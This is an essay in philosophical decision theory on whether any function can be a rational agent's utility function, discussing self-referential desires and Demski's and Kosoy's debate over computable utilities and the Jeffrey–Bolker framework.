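We might also doubt that the description of her desire defines a utility function. The utility of a world depends on whether she maximises expected utility there. In worlds where she has this desire, that depends on her expected utilities, which depend on the utilities we are trying to assign. If she has only this desire and knows herself fully, there is one consistent solution, in which every option is worth 0, but if she also likes apples, there is none. A strong permissivist can say that the description that includes apples doesn't define a utility function, and that strong permissivism is a claim only about utility functions.

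That answer doesn't work for a related desire. Suppose, for simplicity, that each world has one inhabitant, with one utility function. Let *D* be the proposition that the inhabitant has an unsatisfied all-or-nothing desire. If she wants only to be tall, for example, *D* is true if she is short and false if she is tall. Could anyone want only for *D* to be true?

- If *D* is true in her world, she has what she wants. Her desire is satisfied, so *D* is false.
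- If *D* is false in her world, she doesn't have what she wants. Her all-or-nothing desire isn't satisfied, so *D* is true.

So there is no such person, whatever her credences, even though the function that assigns 1 where *D* is true and 0 elsewhere is well defined. The argument doesn't depend on assuming one inhabitant per world. There are always more sets of worlds than worlds, so unless some worlds have enormously many inhabitants, there aren't enough people for each proposition to be somebody's only desire. David Kaplan raised a similar puzzle about whether every proposition could be the only one that somebody is thinking about.

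Strong and propositional permissivism are therefore false, as stated, if worlds settle what everyone in them wants. (The examples with three heights avoided this problem because their worlds settled only someone's height.) The strong permissivist can restrict the claim to functions that ignore facts about people's utilities. The claim would still cover every function of height, pain or wealth, but not a mother who wants her son to get what he wants. The weak claim needs no such restriction, because it doesn't require that every function could be some agent's.

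### Values without worlds

Nobody has thought about a complete world in full detail, so it may seem strange to say that people value worlds. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski 2020) criticises a view called "reductive utility". On this view, worlds are, roughly, complete physical configurations of the universe, a rational agent's utility function assigns a number to each, and a computer program could calculate that number as precisely as we like.

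The last condition excludes many functions. Suppose the program reads a description of a world one digit at a time and must give an approximate answer after finitely many digits. In Demski's example, you may push a button on any day. You get 10 if you ever push it and −10 if you never do. If the description records no push on the first day, the second day and so on, the program can never stop and answer −10, because the next digit might record a push. The same problem arises for the utility function of Edda, who wants to be exactly 180 cm tall. However many zeros the program reads after 180, the next digit might not be zero.

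If rational agents could have only computable utility functions, strong permissivism would be false. Weak permissivism would still be true of worlds described by sequences of digits, because any two such descriptions differ in some digit, and a program can read that digit and assign the worlds different values.

Demski thinks we should drop the requirement, and that this looks less strange once we stop starting from worlds. In a framework developed by Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, agents assign values directly to propositions. The values must satisfy Jeffrey's averaging rule. If *P* stands for the agent's credences and *V* for her values, then

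*V*(*p*) = *P*(*q* given *p*) × *V*(*p* and *q*) + *P*(not *q* given *p*) × *V*(*p* and not *q*).

On the usual view, averages like this ultimately come from the utilities of worlds. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, they needn't come from anything more basic. We can divide a proposition such as "she is in pain but admired" according to who the admirers are, and then divide the results. A world would be a proposition that leaves nothing to add, and the axioms assume that there is always something to add. (Demski doesn't think Jeffrey was committed to this as a matter of philosophy.)

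An agent can then deal with the button by updating her expectations. Suppose her credence that she will never push it is 1/4, and her credence that she will first push it on day *n* is 3/4 × 1/2^*n*. Her prospects are worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5. After one day without a push, her credence that she never will rises to 0.4 and the value falls to 2. After two days, the value is about −1.4. She never has to inspect an endless future. Pushing the button is worth 10, so she should push it at once.

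In a review of the essay, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy replies that this example is too convenient. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the button is pushed on day *n* if the program halts after exactly *n* steps. We can find out what happens on any given day by running the program for that many steps. But the probability that the button is ever pushed is the probability that a random program eventually halts. This is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute as accurately as we like. So moving from worlds to propositions doesn't guarantee that an agent can calculate her values.

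Kosoy also doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions, and finds discontinuous ones poorly motivated, partly because an agent with one may have no best plan. For example, suppose pushing the button on day *n* is worth 10 − 1/*n* and never pushing it is worth −10. Pushing it a day later is always better, but never pushing it is the worst option. Demski wants to avoid ruling out any coherent preferences that people might have.

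For permissivism, Demski's position seems stronger. A theory of how agents calculate may reasonably begin with continuous functions, as Kosoy prefers. But Nils, who wanted to be as tall as possible without reaching 180 cm, also lacked a best option, and that didn't make his values irrational. Still, Kosoy's example shows that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework doesn't make every such agent possible if agents must be able to compute their expectations. Demski later said that we can attach values to propositions whether or not we care about computability.

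### Restating the two claims

If there are no worlds, both permissivist claims need new formulations. A better version of the strong claim is that a rational agent could assign propositions any values that obey the averaging rule for some set of credences. The agent couldn't assign just any numbers, because if two incompatible propositions are each worth 5, the rule requires their disjunction to be worth 5 too.

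Assigning utilities to propositions makes it harder to separate values from beliefs. Suppose *p* and *q* are incompatible, *p* is worth 0, *q* is worth 10 and "*p* or *q*" is worth 2. The agent's credence in *q*, given that one of them is true, must then be 0.2. If only worlds had utilities, we could change an agent's credences without changing any utilities, but we can't do this when propositions have them too, so the free-credence and any-credence readings are nearly equivalent.

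Some of the difficult cases also disappear. If the propositions about height concern only ranges, however narrow, Edda has no proposition to care about, but Jonas can still want to be at least 180 cm tall.

The weak claim is more awkward to restate. It could be that, for any two incompatible propositions, we can add details to each until some rational agent values the two detailed propositions differently, and would continue to do so whatever further details we added. The difference has to survive further details because it is too easy to satisfy the simpler claim that, for any two propositions that aren't equivalent, some rational agent values them differently. For example, someone who cares only about whether they have cancer will assign different values to a positive and a negative test.

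With finitely many worlds, this is equivalent to the original weak claim, because we can add details until we reach single worlds, but without worlds it is weaker. Bacon thinks nobody should care whether Harry is bald once all the exact facts are settled. But if we can always add more exact facts, they are never all settled. We can add to "Harry is bald" that his hairs are slightly thicker, and to "Harry isn't bald" that they are slightly thinner, and Bacon allows people to care about that difference. To express his disagreement with Spencer, we would have to add the same exact details to both propositions and ask whether a rational person's values for them must get closer as we add more.
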